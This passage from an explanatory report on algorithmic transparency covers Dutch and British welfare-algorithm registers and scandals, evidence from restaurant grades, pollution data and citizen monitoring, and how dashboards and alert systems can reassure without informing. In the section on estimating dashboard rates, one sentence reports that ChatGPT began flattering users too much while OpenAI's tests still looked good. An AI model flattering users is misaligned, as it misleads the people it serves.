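*Algorithm Registers* (Nieuwenhuizen, 2025) reports that Dutch watchdogs and oversight authorities did not currently find registers useful, which also challenges the reply's assumption that registers give specialists what they need. Peljto and colleagues note one reason from Nieuwenhuizen's research, which is that only 5% of entries included an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights. Nieuwenhuizen concludes that registers should be designed for these intermediaries if their purpose is to let outsiders hold the government to account.

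*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026), a small study of one Dutch city, examined what was missing from the register entry for Avola, software that applies the legal rules on welfare eligibility and advises caseworkers. The eight participants were four municipal employees, two people from a municipal ombudsman's office and two from campaign organisations, one of them Open State Foundation. In workshops, six of the eight received a map of everything the entry revealed about the system and added whatever they thought was missing or unclear.

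| Group | What its members added or asked |
|---|---|
| Campaign organisations | Who carried out the impact assessments, when, and for which version of the software? What do the incident reports contain? |
| Ombudsman's office | Does the resident know which data the city is using? Which department handles requests for information? |
| Municipal staff | Which politicians commission and approve the system, and whom they answer to |

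These questions have little in common, so one page is unlikely to answer them all. One of the ombudsman's staff said the register gave "the illusion of explanatory power" and that the office cared more about how a decision affected a resident than about how the system worked. A campaigner noted the entry's emphasis on a caseworker always making the final decision, but said readers could not tell from it under what conditions caseworkers decide. Caseworkers may be short of time, for example, or have to justify every departure from the software's advice. The caseworker's role would probably reassure a lay reader, but a specialist would want to know how often caseworkers overrule the software.

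The entry recorded that the city had carried out a data protection assessment and a fundamental rights assessment, but not what they found. Respondents in ICTU's interviews, too, asked for links to such assessments, a named contact and a record of changes to each entry. Those with technical skills valued being able to download the data, a feature that a casual visitor would hardly notice. The British two-tier design, which puts a plain summary above the technical material, can accommodate much of this.

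However, a second tier can contain only what somebody has recorded. The municipality gave de Troya and colleagues the fundamental rights assessment for Avola, a document few outsiders would ever see. The form asked how the city measured the software's errors, and the answer was that errors happened but were "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them. A campaigner who obtained the assessment through a freedom of information request would still not have learned how often Avola was wrong.

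## Does publication change what operators do?

Publication changes what an operator does only if somebody reacts to the information and the operator has a reason to care about that reaction. A campaigner who found out how often Avola was wrong, for example, would still need the city to fix it. Researchers have measured whether publication changes the conduct of restaurants, polluters, road builders and clinics, but they have done so much less often for operators of algorithms.

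### The action cycle

In *The Political Economy of Transparency*, Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004) studied laws that make companies and public bodies publish specific facts at regular intervals, such as the fat content of a biscuit or the chemicals a factory releases. This approach is known as targeted transparency. The laws don't tell a factory to release less. They rely on a chain of reactions that Fung and colleagues call the action cycle:

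1. An organisation publishes new information because the law requires it.
2. Readers notice the information and understand it.
3. Some of them act differently, for example by buying another product.
4. The organisation notices the change and works out the reason.
5. It improves its product or conduct to win those people back.

Hospital error reporting shows how disclosure can fail to change what operators do. In 1999 the US Institute of Medicine reported that medical errors in hospitals killed between 44,000 and 98,000 Americans a year, and that some hospitals were ten times safer than others. Several states required hospitals to disclose errors, but Fung and colleagues judged these systems ineffective. Most patients ignored hospital report cards and relied on their doctors, family and friends. Many had little choice of hospital anyway, so dangerous hospitals were at little risk of losing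 them.

Losses along the chain also multiply. Suppose a city publishes the error rate of an algorithm that has wrongly rejected 1,000 applicants. If 10% of them see the figure, half of those understand it, and a fifth of those who understand it complain, the city will receive ten complaints. If its staff record the complaints as ordinary delays, the managers responsible for the algorithm will not hear about them.

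Disclosure can change behavior and still miss its goal. Food labels were supposed to reduce heart disease, but some dieters used them to choose products that were low in calories and high in saturated fat. American factories reported lower releases of toxic chemicals, but some had switched to unlisted chemicals that may have been more toxic, and others had only changed how they estimated their releases. A platform could similarly reduce the published share of political posts in its feed by defining "political" more narrowly.

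### Seeing without power

Ananny and Crawford (2018), in *Seeing without knowing*, object that people often mistake seeing a system for being able to understand and govern it. One of the ten limits of transparency they describe is that it can be disconnected from power. If an organisation can ignore what the public learns, exposure may only make people more cynical. They also criticise the assumption that individuals have the time and skill to find information, interpret it and bring about change. *Transparent to whom?* likewise concludes that nobody can hold algorithms accountable without a critical audience.

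This challenges Fung and colleagues less than it may seem, because their cycle also depends on readers having some power. They found that labels on hazardous chemicals in workplaces had little impact, partly because workers had few other jobs to choose from and little influence over conditions. The disagreement is about how often readers have enough power. People who depend on benefits can't go elsewhere the way a diner can choose another restaurant.

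### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of unsanitary restaurant kitchens. A month later the county voted to make restaurants display their latest hygiene grade (A, B or C) in the window. *What Makes Transparency Work?* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2009) presents this as a model of targeted transparency because people see the grade when they are choosing where to eat.

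Much of the evidence came from Jin and Leslie's *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), which combined inspection results with the sales tax records of 13,544 restaurants. Before hygiene grades were published, a restaurant's revenue did not respond to its hygiene score. Afterwards, restaurants with an A earned about 5% more than those with a B. Jin and Leslie estimated that the grades raised inspection scores by about 5%.

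Jin and Leslie found that restaurant hygiene grades reduced hospital admissions for foodborne illness by 20%. They compared these admissions with those in the rest of California and with admissions for other digestive disorders. The reduction suggests that kitchens became cleaner, and that scores didn't rise only because inspectors had become more generous.

Nearly 30 jurisdictions worldwide later adopted restaurant grades. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that officials or commentators cited the fall in illness in 61% of the policy debates it identified. But when Ho and colleagues extended the hospital data from five years to 26, they found another explanation for the fall.

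A large salmonella outbreak, caused mainly by contaminated eggs, had hit Southern California a few years before the grades. Illness was already falling when the grades arrived in January 1998, and it fell at least as fast in neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade its restaurants:

| Year | Salmonella cases per 100,000 people, Los Angeles | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
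| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Ho and colleagues also ran a placebo test, applying Jin and Leslie's statistical model to the other Southern California counties as if they had introduced grades in 1998. The estimated effect was about as large as the one in Los Angeles. When they compared Los Angeles with its neighbours and corrected a flaw in the model, the effect of the grades disappeared.

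Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that admissions did fall in Los Angeles compared with the rest of the state. They acknowledged that the difference from the rest of Southern California was insignificant, and suggested that the grades might have had benefits beyond the county's borders. Restaurant chains, for example, could have improved their kitchens across the region. But such spillover cannot explain why illness fell in 1996 and 1997, before the grades existed.

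Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on revenue and inspection scores, so there is still good evidence that diners respond to grades. Without the finding that illness fell, however, it is much less certain that kitchens became cleaner. The Transparency Policy Project, which Fung, Graham and Weil direct, acknowledges some evidence that inspectors have become more lenient over time. *Fudging the Nudge*, Ho's earlier study of more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions, found grade inflation in San Diego and large inconsistencies among inspectors in New York.

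*Digitizing Disclosure* examines how both customers and restaurants respond to published scores. When the review site Yelp posted San Francisco's hygiene scores, customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to other restaurants. A prominent warning on the worst restaurants' pages reduced purchase intentions by a further 9%, and restaurants that received the warning became less likely to earn a second one. The last finding suggests that owners responded, though it too depends on inspectors' scores.

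### Pollution figures

Researchers can measure air quality without relying on an inspector's judgement. In 2008 the US embassy in Beijing began tweeting hourly readings from its own pollution monitor, which greatly increased attention to the city's air, according to the University of Queensland's *Real-time air quality data 'life saving'* (2022). American embassies in many other countries did the same.

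Jha and La Nauze (2022), in *US Embassy air-quality tweets led to global health benefits*, studied more than 40 diplomatic sites in places with poor existing monitoring. They found that the embassy programme substantially reduced fine-particle pollution and the risk of premature death. The University of Queensland (2022) put the health benefits in the median city at A$171 million a year.

The embassies had no authority over local polluters, so somebody else must have acted. Burke, a researcher quoted in Schoenberger's article about the study, presumes that greater awareness pushed local officials to do something. The fall in pollution fits that explanation but doesn't prove it. The United States did not choose the cities at random, so the estimate depends on a prediction of how polluted their air would have been without the monitors.

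#### When officials control the readings

The embassies had little reason to make a foreign city's air look cleaner than it was, but Chinese local officials did. The central government relied on them to report pollution and judged them partly on the results. It then began to replace their reports with automatic monitoring, city by city.

The air in a city doesn't suddenly get dirtier on the day its monitors become automatic, so a jump in the reported figures on that day shows how wrong the earlier figures were. Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, analysed 654 such changeovers. Reported levels of PM10, particles small enough to inhale, rose by 35% immediately and stayed higher. If the new readings were right, the old ones had been about 26% too low:

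1 − (1 ÷ 1.35) = 0.26

Greenstone and colleagues also found that under-reporting was worse in poorer cities and more polluted ones, where residents most needed a warning. After automation, people searched online more often for face masks and air filters, apparently because they had believed the old figures and protected themselves too little. The study shows that more accurate figures changed readers' behaviour, but not that officials then reduced pollution.

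#### Complaints about polluters

A field experiment in China tested whether complaints based on published data change how industrial plants behave. Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues (2024), in *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?*, used emissions data that large plants already had to publish. They randomly assigned plants to face public complaints on the social network Weibo, private complaints, or none. Volunteers made the complaints when a plant broke the emissions limits.

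Public complaints to the regulator reduced violations by about 62%, while private complaints had a smaller effect. Regulators also made more effort when the researchers added likes and shares to a complaint, which suggests that they cared how many people were watching. Other plants did not start polluting more, so regulators had apparently not just moved their attention from one plant to another.

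The plants in the comparison group also had to publish their emissions, so the improvement came from people using the data in public, not from publication alone. It also depended on a regulator that could punish the plants.

### Roads in Indonesia and clinics in Uganda

Supporters of transparency often hope that citizens can monitor public services themselves. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) compared citizen monitoring with official inspection in an experiment in more than 600 Indonesian villages that were building roads with public money. To estimate how much money was missing, engineers dug samples from the finished roads to work out how much material they contained, checked local prices and wages, and compared the likely cost with what officials said they had spent.

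In Olken's study, some villages learned that government auditors would definitely check their project, when the usual chance was about 4%. The certainty of an audit reduced missing money by about 8 percentage points. In other villages, Olken sent out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for their spending. More people came, but on average this had little effect on how much money went missing.

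The invitations reduced the money missing from wages, but not the money missing from materials, which made up most of the cost. Villagers who had worked on the road knew what they had been paid, but could not easily tell how much gravel was under the surface. Similarly, people affected by an algorithm can recognise a mistake in their own case but cannot see how often it happens to others.

Auditors also presented their findings at village meetings, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of inspection from that of publicity.

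A study in Uganda seemed to show that citizens could achieve far more. In *Power to the People*, Björkman and Svensson (2009) studied 50 rural clinics and their communities. In half of the communities, local organisations presented a report card on the clinic's performance and held meetings where residents and staff agreed on improvements. After a year, deaths among children under five were 33% lower in these communities than in the others.

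Raffler, Posner and Parkerson closely modelled a larger experiment on this one and reported it in *The Weakness of Bottom-Up Accountability* (2019):

| | Björkman and Svensson | Raffler, Posner and Parkerson |
|---|---|---|
| Health centres | 50 | 376 |
| Child deaths | Down 33% | No effect |
| Use of the health centres | Up 20% for outpatients | No effect |
| Treatment | Improved | Modest improvement |

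The second result is more precise because the experiment was much larger, but the first was not necessarily wrong. Ugandan health services had improved between the two studies, so there may have been less for report cards to improve. Raffler and colleagues also found no evidence that the modest improvement in treatment came from citizens monitoring the staff. Staff may have responded to the report cards and meetings rather than to pressure from patients.

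### When readers have leverage

Disclosure worked best in these studies when the reaction could hurt the discloser. A restaurant with a bad grade lost customers, and a Chinese plant faced a regulator whose inaction was visible to the public. Ugandan patients could complain, but they could not dismiss a nurse or withhold the clinic's budget.

A third party can put pressure on an operator when readers of its published data cannot. Since 1975 American banks have had to publish data on their mortgage lending, which now include borrowers' race and income. Few borrowers are likely to study the tables, but *From Food to Finance* (Fung, Graham and colleagues, 2005) explains that regulators can consider the data when a bank asks permission to merge with or buy another. Banks therefore have a reason to care about the figures even if no customer switches banks because of them.

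Fung and colleagues stress that information has to reach people where and when they make a choice, as a restaurant's hygiene grade does when it is posted in the window. Disclosers also need time to respond. A car company may notice falling sales after a bad safety rating and still need three or four years to design a safer model. A platform can change its ranking within days, so engineering time would be a poor excuse for ignoring a bad dashboard reading.

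The organisation under scrutiny should not control the measurement, because it can distort the results, as China's earlier pollution figures show. The Indonesian engineers dug up the road themselves, and the embassies ran their own monitors.

Most algorithm registers meet few of these conditions. Agencies write their own entries, and residents rarely see an entry when they receive a decision and usually can't take their case elsewhere. If registers change what operators do, they probably do so through a different mechanism.

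### Writing an entry that nobody reads

Organisations sometimes change before the public has reacted to what they disclose. Fung and colleagues found that American manufacturers, anticipating how people would respond, promised drastic cuts in toxic pollution nearly a year before the first figures became public.

Nieuwenhuizen found signs of something similar among Dutch agencies. She interviewed 27 people who produce algorithm registers or are supposed to use them, and analysed 33 policy documents. Although watchdogs got little from the registers, she concluded that having to fill them in could discipline the agencies.

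Preparing an entry can change what an agency does even if nobody reads it. The agency first has to find out which algorithms it uses, then judge their risks, collect the documentation and review what it will tell the public, as Nieuwenhuizen and van Vliet (2023) describe in *AI Registers for Public Organizations*. Along the way, an official may discover that nobody has checked a program for bias, or that nobody is responsible for it, and the agency can then fix the problem.

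The people Nieuwenhuizen and van Vliet interviewed mentioned greater awareness, better decisions and earlier identification of risks. One thought that for algorithms this "disciplining effect" had only advantages. Another complained that organisations wanted a register but did not provide the time or money to maintain it, so the register became "a kind of token gesture".

Utrecht University's *Algorithmic transparency in government*, a summary of Nieuwenhuizen's doctoral thesis, makes the stronger claim that agencies often improve their processes because they have to show them. But interviews can only show that people believe this happens. Some interviewees managed the registers and may have wanted to see a benefit in their own work. Dutch agencies registered their algorithms at different times, so a researcher could test the effect by comparing error rates or successful appeals before and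 after each registration. In the 2025 article, Nieuwenhuizen calls the effect "potential" and describes registers as "a meaningful box-ticking exercise" for public organisations.

Much also depends on what information officials have to enter. An official who must enter an error rate has to calculate it first, while one who only has to tick "monitored" can do so without examining the program. Avola's assessment shows that officials may answer even a direct question evasively if nobody rejects the answer.

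The effect may also fade. Nieuwenhuizen and van Vliet compare it to the Panopticon, a prison design in which inmates behave because a guard might be watching. Officials who learn over several years that nobody checks their entries have less reason to take care over them. Occasional checks by a journalist or regulator could therefore influence many more entries than those checked.

### How harmful welfare algorithms came to light

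#### Rotterdam

In 2017, Rotterdam began using a machine-learning model to score welfare recipients and help decide whom to investigate for fraud. The Rotterdam Court of Audit, which examines the city's spending and policies, warned in 2021 that the model could produce biased results. The city stopped using the model that year.

The public still could not see how the model had worked. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, spent two years trying to get the training data, the model file and the code. It relied mainly on records requests, but the city also accidentally included training data in the files for some charts it released. The journalists could then run the model, varying one characteristic of an imaginary person at a time to see how the score changed. The investigation, published in 2023, found that being a woman, having children or speaking poor Dutch could raise a person's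 score.

The auditors got the model stopped, and the journalists then explained to the public what had been wrong with it. People could have learned from a typical register entry that the model existed and perhaps what its data sources were, but the entry would not have allowed them to test it.

#### The British benefits department

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions uses machine learning to look for possible fraud in claims for Universal Credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes. In February 2024 its staff analysed whether the system was fair and found that it selected people for investigation unevenly by age, disability, marital status and nationality.

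*The Guardian*'s *Revealed: bias found in AI system used to detect UK benefits fraud* made the bias public in December 2024, drawing on an analysis that the campaign group Public Law Project had obtained through a freedom of information request. About a week earlier, the newspaper had reported that no central government department had added a system to the national register since registration became mandatory.

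The department had therefore measured the problem but not published the result. Even after the story appeared, it kept using the system and argued that staff always make the final decision. That safeguard may prevent some wrongful refusals, but the person selected still faces an investigation and may wait longer for money.

#### UWV and the website visitors

The third case is UWV, the Dutch benefits agency. Its register entry for sorting reports about claimants gives no error rate. In July 2023 the broadcaster NOS revealed that an earlier UWV fraud algorithm had used illegally collected data about visitors to the agency's websites. NL Times' *Benefits agency re-examining 460 fraud cases over illegally collected data* (2023) reports that UWV then reopened 460 closed cases to see whether the algorithm had played a decisive role. The people involved had been fined, lost their benefits or been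 told to repay money.

A self-written register entry probably would not have revealed this problem, because an agency would have to know that its data collection was illegal and then disclose it against its own interest. But an entry that named website visits as a data source might have prompted a privacy lawyer to ask whether UWV was allowed to use them.

#### What the three cases can show

Auditors, campaigners and journalists uncovered the problems in these three cases, and records requests were essential in two of them. None of the problems came to light through a register.

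Scandals are weaker evidence against registers than they seem, because they are a biased sample. If an official notices a flaw while filling in an entry and fixes it, there is no story to report. The cases show that registers failed to catch some serious problems, but not how many others registers prevented.

After exposure, UWV reopened old cases, while the DWP carried on. One scandal also doesn't necessarily make other agencies more careful. Looking back on 2023, the Dutch data protection authority saw hardly any improvement since parliament investigated the childcare benefits scandal, which brought down the government in 2021. DutchNews.nl's *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024) reports that the authority's examples included an algorithm that DUO, the education agency, had used to look for fraud in student grants.

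Unlike a newspaper, the authority can rule that an agency has broken the law. In November 2024 it found that DUO's algorithm was discriminatory and violated data protection law, as DataGuidance's *Netherlands* reports. The algorithm had scored students partly by their type of education.

### A published method with hidden problems

OxRec, the Dutch probation service's algorithm for estimating the risk that someone will reoffend, shows that even a detailed scientific publication may not reveal how a system works in practice. Inspectors criticised the tool in February 2026. One of its developers, Seena Fazel, pointed out that the version for Dutch prisoners and people on probation had appeared in an open-access, peer-reviewed journal (NL Times, 2026).

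That article was public, but it did not show how probation officers were using the tool. Finding that out took people with access to the organisation. The inspectors warned that staff might rely on the tool too heavily, and an internal podcast had reportedly told employees that their own assessment without OxRec was "as reliable as flipping a coin".

The inspectors' conclusions are also disputed. They reported that the tool underestimated the risk of reoffending. Its defenders used simulated data for 100,000 people to argue that the inspectors had overstated the effect. Because the method was public, other researchers can at least examine this part of the argument. Without waiting for researchers to settle the dispute, the head of the main probation organisation called the findings "very confrontational" and said much had to change, DutchNews.nl reported.

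### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to do better than Rotterdam with Smart Check, a program for deciding which welfare applications needed closer investigation. The city listed the program in its public algorithm register, consulted outside experts and welfare recipients, and tested it for bias before using it on real applications. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI*, a 2025 investigation by *MIT Technology Review*, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw*, describes what happened.

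The first version wrongly flagged migrants more often than Dutch nationals. The developers adjusted the weight of different cases in the training data, which greatly reduced the difference in their tests. In 2023 the city ran a three-month pilot with real applications, and the program instead wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It was also no better than caseworkers at finding the applications that deserved investigation.

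The city abandoned Smart Check at the end of that year. This is a rare case of a government publishing a welfare algorithm before a scandal and dropping it after disappointing results. But neither the register entry nor consultation stopped the program. The city went ahead with the pilot even though a council representing welfare recipients had already opposed Smart Check.

The city changed its mind because of the pilot, which let officials see how caseworkers performed without the program and whom the program wrongly flagged. Officials had also said in advance that the program should be fairer and more effective than existing practice, so they could not easily present the results as a success. Openness also helped, though less. The city gave the journalists access to the model and data, so they could check the city's account of the failure.

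## How can a reader tell information from reassurance?

Amsterdam's officials could judge Smart Check because they had defined success in advance. Readers of a public dashboard rarely have such a standard. How much a green light or a low number should reassure them depends on how often the display would look the same if something were wrong.

### Two green lights

Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, makes this exact. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that an algorithm is doing serious harm this month, and then sees a green light. The formula is:

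chance of harm after green = (chance of harm × how often the light is green when there is harm) ÷ how often the light is green overall

Here are two imaginary dashboards:

| | Dashboard A | Dashboard B |
|---|---|---|
| Green when all is well | 95% | 90% |
| Green when there is serious harm | 90% | 20% |
| Chance of harm after a green light | 19% | 5% |
| Chance of harm after a red light | 33% | 67% |

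For Dashboard A's green light, the sum is:

(0.20 × 0.90) ÷ (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.95) = 0.18 ÷ 0.94 = 0.19

A green light on Dashboard A is almost uninformative, because it lowers the reader's estimate of the chance of a bad month only from 20% to 19%. A does give fewer false alarms than B, turning red in 5% of good months rather than 10%, but only because it rarely turns red at all.

Readers can agree that B is the better dashboard even if they disagree about the starting figure of 20%. B is eight times as likely to turn red when there is harm as when there is none (80% against 10%), while A is only twice as likely (10% against 5%). A more pessimistic reader who started at 50% would lower that estimate to 18% after a green light from B and raise it to 89% after a red one.

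Twelve green months in a row from Dashboard A would lower a reader's estimate of the chance of harm from 20% to about 12%, but only if each month's reading were independent of the others. A dashboard that misses a fault in January because nobody measures it will miss it again in February.

### Estimating the rates

Dashboards don't come with these rates, so somebody has to estimate them. One way is to check what the dashboard showed during past incidents. OpenAI's tests, for instance, looked good in the week that ChatGPT began flattering users too much. But there are usually few incidents to learn from. If a dashboard turned red in eight of ten known cases, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. The estimate will also tend to be too high, because it leaves out incidents that nobody noticed, and the dashboard probably missed many of those too.

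Planted test cases avoid this problem. Someone outside the team can alter a copy of old data, for example by moving one party's posts up the feed, and see whether the dashboard turns red. The team should not know which weeks contain the change. The team should also run unaltered weeks through the dashboard to learn how often it raises a false alarm.

A third method is to compare the display with independent data, as Greenstone and colleagues did when automatic monitors replaced Chinese officials' pollution reports. In *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026), three Meta employees, Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, propose a version that uses records platforms already hold. When a platform reverses a removal without new evidence, it admits a mistake, so the number of these reversals is a minimum for the number of wrongful removals. In their example, a platform removes a million posts, aims for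 an error rate of no more than 3%, and reverses 47,000 of the removals. By its own account, at least 4.7% of the removals were wrong, so it missed its target. This would be false only if more than 36% of the reversals were not admissions of error.

People who appeal are not typical of everyone whose posts a platform removes. That would matter for an estimate of total mistakes, but not for a minimum, because mistakes that nobody appealed can only raise the total. However, the method can't show that a platform stayed within the 3% limit. If users could appeal only 20,000 of the million removals, reversals could never exceed 2%, so the check could not detect a breach. Agarwal and colleagues want platforms to report such a result as "uninformative" rather than as a pass. Their paper is theoretical and includes no test of any platform.

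Figures from outside reviewers offer a more independent comparison, but they are easy to misuse. eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* reports that independent dispute bodies overturned platforms' decisions in 52% of the cases they resolved in the first half of 2025. Users choose which disputes to pursue, and they had brought only about 1,800, so the figure doesn't mean that platforms get half of all their decisions wrong.

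### How forecasters keep score

Weather forecasters have worked on a similar problem for more than a century. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she gives a 30% chance of rain. Kolassa gives an example with 64 forecasts:

| Forecast chance | Number of forecasts | How often the event happened |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 | 25% |
| 25% | 16 | 19% |
| 50% | 20 | 45% |
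| 75% | 12 | 75% |
| 100% | 8 | 88% |

The forecasts in the middle are roughly right, while those at the extremes are overconfident. On a dashboard, the top row would be the all-clear. In this example it was wrong a quarter of the time, but that is only two events in eight forecasts.

A forecast can be well calibrated without being useful. If it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance every day is perfectly calibrated but no help in deciding when to carry an umbrella. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed a score that rewards both calibration and distinguishing rainy days from dry ones. In its usual modern form, the Brier score, where lower is better, is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

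Suppose a dashboard states each week the chance that an independent check will find a serious fault. The table compares it with two lazier dashboards, one that always gives the average and one that always gives the all-clear:

| Week | Fault found? | Forecast | Squared error | Squared error of "always 20%" | Squared error of "always 0%" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 10% | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0 |
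| 2 | No | 10% | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 3 | No | 20% | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 4 | Yes | 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 1 |
| 5 | No | 30% | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Brier score | | | 0.038 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The permanent all-clear was right in four weeks out of five and still has the worst score.

Brier worried that forecasters would start "playing the system", choosing forecasts to improve their scores rather than to report what they expected. His score, where lower is better, gives them little reason to do this. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 70% can expect a score of 0.21 if she says so and 0.30 if she says rain is certain.

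A forecast needs more than accuracy. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguishes consistency, quality and value. A forecast is consistent if it matches what the forecaster really thinks, has quality if it matches what then happens, and has value if it helps somebody make a better decision. Facebook's executives prevented consistency when they shelved an embarrassing report. JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a guide by meteorologists, gives the example of forecasting clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which is nearly always right but of little use. A chatbot tracker that asked only easy questions would be of similarly little use.

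### Which dashboards could publish their own errors?

Weather services can publish a record of their errors because they can check each forecast against the actual weather a few days later. Penn State's *Assessing Forecast Accuracy* shows the average errors of the US government's main forecast centre from 1972 to 2017. The centre's forecasts of daily high temperatures are typically off by 3 to 4 degrees Fahrenheit three or four days ahead, and by 5 to 6 degrees a week ahead.

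Dashboards could publish how often they are wrong. This would be easiest for a tracker of chatbots' answers about voting, because election officials know the correct deadlines. They could recheck 200 scored answers each month, and the tracker could publish how many it had scored incorrectly. An observatory that issues alerts about suspicious accounts could publish each alert alongside what its investigation later found. For a register, an auditor could check 50 random entries a year and publish the share that contained a mistake.

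Feed dashboards are harder to check because only the platform has a full record of what it showed everyone. The EU's data access rules might let researchers compare a dashboard's readings with those records months later.

The EU already requires platforms to publish error figures for their automated moderation, and some are unflattering. In the reports that Trujillo and colleagues collected, Facebook put its recall at 52%, so by its own estimate its systems missed nearly half of the content that broke its rules.

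### How a display can reassure without informing

A percentage can mislead readers who do not know what it is a percentage of. TikTok reported a recall of 93.8%, which should be the share of all rule-breaking content that its systems caught. But Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* describes the figure as the share of violating content that automated systems handled before any human review. That suggests TikTok counted only the violations it had found. If so, harmful videos it never noticed could multiply without changing the figure. Removal counts, such as Instagram's, which fell 91% without explanation, also leave out the violations a platform missed.

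Averages can hide a group that is being harmed. Suppose an agency decides 100,000 benefit claims, 5,000 of them from recent migrants:

| | Error rate, migrants | Error rate, everyone else | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 21% | 1% | 2.0% |
| This year | 25% | 0.5% | 1.7% |

A dashboard with only the last column would show an improvement in a year when the program got worse for the people it already treated worst. For this reason, JWGFVR recommends splitting results into similar groups, but warns that each group needs enough cases to give a reliable figure.

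Operators can also choose a flattering measure. EU rules require platforms to report accuracy without defining it, as Agarwal and colleagues point out. A platform may re-examine a random sample of its decisions, which takes time and money, or report the share of decisions it did not reverse on appeal. The second figure will look good if few people appeal.

Even a well-chosen measure covers only the cases the operator includes in it. Between two inventories, US agencies moved about one in six of their most sensitive AI systems out of the top category, and no longer had to answer questions about those systems' risks. A platform with an error target for "political content" could meet that target by classifying the difficult posts as something else.

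Goodhart's law is the idea that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The method based on reversed removals is vulnerable to this. The platform in the example could bring its 47,000 reversals below the 3% line by rejecting 20,000 valid appeals. This would improve its published record but leave the people it had wronged worse off. Agarwal and colleagues therefore say that a falling number of reversals always needs an explanation and is never an improvement in itself.

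Finally, a figure may come without a threshold for concern or a consequence for crossing it. A reader may learn that a feed shows one party's posts 1.2 times as often as a chronological feed would, but not whether that is normal or whether anyone would have to act if the figure rose to 1.5. The EU's reporting rules have the same gap. Platforms must disclose how accurate their moderation was but don't have to commit to a target beforehand, so no result counts as a failure.

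### The colour-coded terror alert

In March 2002, six months after the September 11 attacks, the US government introduced the Homeland Security Advisory System, which had five color-coded levels of risk, from green (low) to red (severe). Like a transparency dashboard for algorithms, it told the public about a danger they could not see for themselves, and the officials who ran it kept most of the evidence secret. In *Color Bind* (2007), Shapiro and Cohen argue that the system failed because its designers took the public's trust for granted and gave it no way to regain that trust once lost.

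According to KVIA, a Texas television station, the US Homeland Security Advisory System never went below yellow, the middle of its five colours, in its nine years. Americans therefore could not compare an ordinary week with a safe one. By January 2008 the government had raised the level to orange seven times and to red once, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Homeland Security Advisory System*.

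The directive that created the US terrorism alert system did not explain what made a risk "high" rather than "elevated", although an earlier government plan had described the kind of intelligence that would trigger each level. The reasons given for particular changes were sometimes hard to believe. According to a Department of Homeland Security chronology, one official reason for lowering the level from orange on 27 February 2003 was that the Muslim pilgrimage season had ended. But an anonymous official told reporters that the administration wanted room to raise the level when the Iraq war began, without going to red. The level returned to orange 18 days later. In July 2005, after the London bombings, the department raised the level for public transport while saying it had "no specific, credible information suggesting an imminent attack here".

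The president also stood to gain from alerts. Shapiro and Cohen cite research that found George W. Bush's approval rating rose by about three points after the alert level went up. This gave people a reason to discount alerts, though it does not prove that officials timed them for political gain. By August 2004, 40% of Americans thought politics was at least part of the motive.

The color-coded threat alert system reached people. In polls from 2003 and early 2004, 73% of respondents could name the current level, far more than have heard of any algorithm register. But only 9% said they had changed their daily routine because of an alert, and they had little reason to. In *Modifying the Color-Coded Threat Alert System*, the security writer Schneier (2009) argues that an alert is ineffective if it creates a vague feeling of dread and gives people nothing to do.

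Nationwide alerts were also too broad. If an alert raises the chance of an attack to 10% and covers 1,000 equally likely targets, the risk to each is 1 in 10,000. If it covers ten banks, the risk to each is 1 in 100, and extra guards may be worth the money. The August 2004 alert named the financial sector in New York, northern New Jersey and Washington, but most earlier alerts covered the whole country. A survey of 145 cities put their extra security costs at $70 million for each week of heightened alert.

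In 2009, the Homeland Security Advisory System Task Force concluded that the threat level was easier to raise than to lower. DHS's *Homeland Security Advisory System* (2010) shows that the orange level for air travel, in place since August 2006, was still in force in November 2010. The task force proposed that any raised level should lapse after 15 days unless credible intelligence justified keeping it, and that officials should explain afterwards what became of each threat. It also credited the system with helping local agencies and companies plan their responses, so the colours were more useful to institutions than to the public.

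In 2011 the US government replaced its colour-coded terrorism warnings with alerts that carry an expiry date and require a credible threat. *The Problem of Warning* (Grossman, 2015) found that the new system had been "silent since its inception". The public could not tell from the silence whether no threat had been serious enough or officials had set the threshold too high.

### When false alarms teach people to stop looking

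Every terror alert that passes without an attack or an arrest makes people less likely to believe the next one. Shapiro and Cohen point out that this happens even when an alert works, because attackers who give up leave nothing for the public to see. Phoenix put its police on twelve-hour shifts for the first orange alert in September 2002 but did not repeat such measures for later ones. Utah raised its own alert level for the first one but stayed at yellow for those that followed. These are only two examples, and officials there may have been reacting to the vagueness of the alerts as much as to the lack of attacks.

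A dashboard that watches for rare problems will produce many false alarms even if it is good. JWGFVR illustrates the arithmetic with an invented year of rain forecasts:

| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast rain | 82 days | 38 days |
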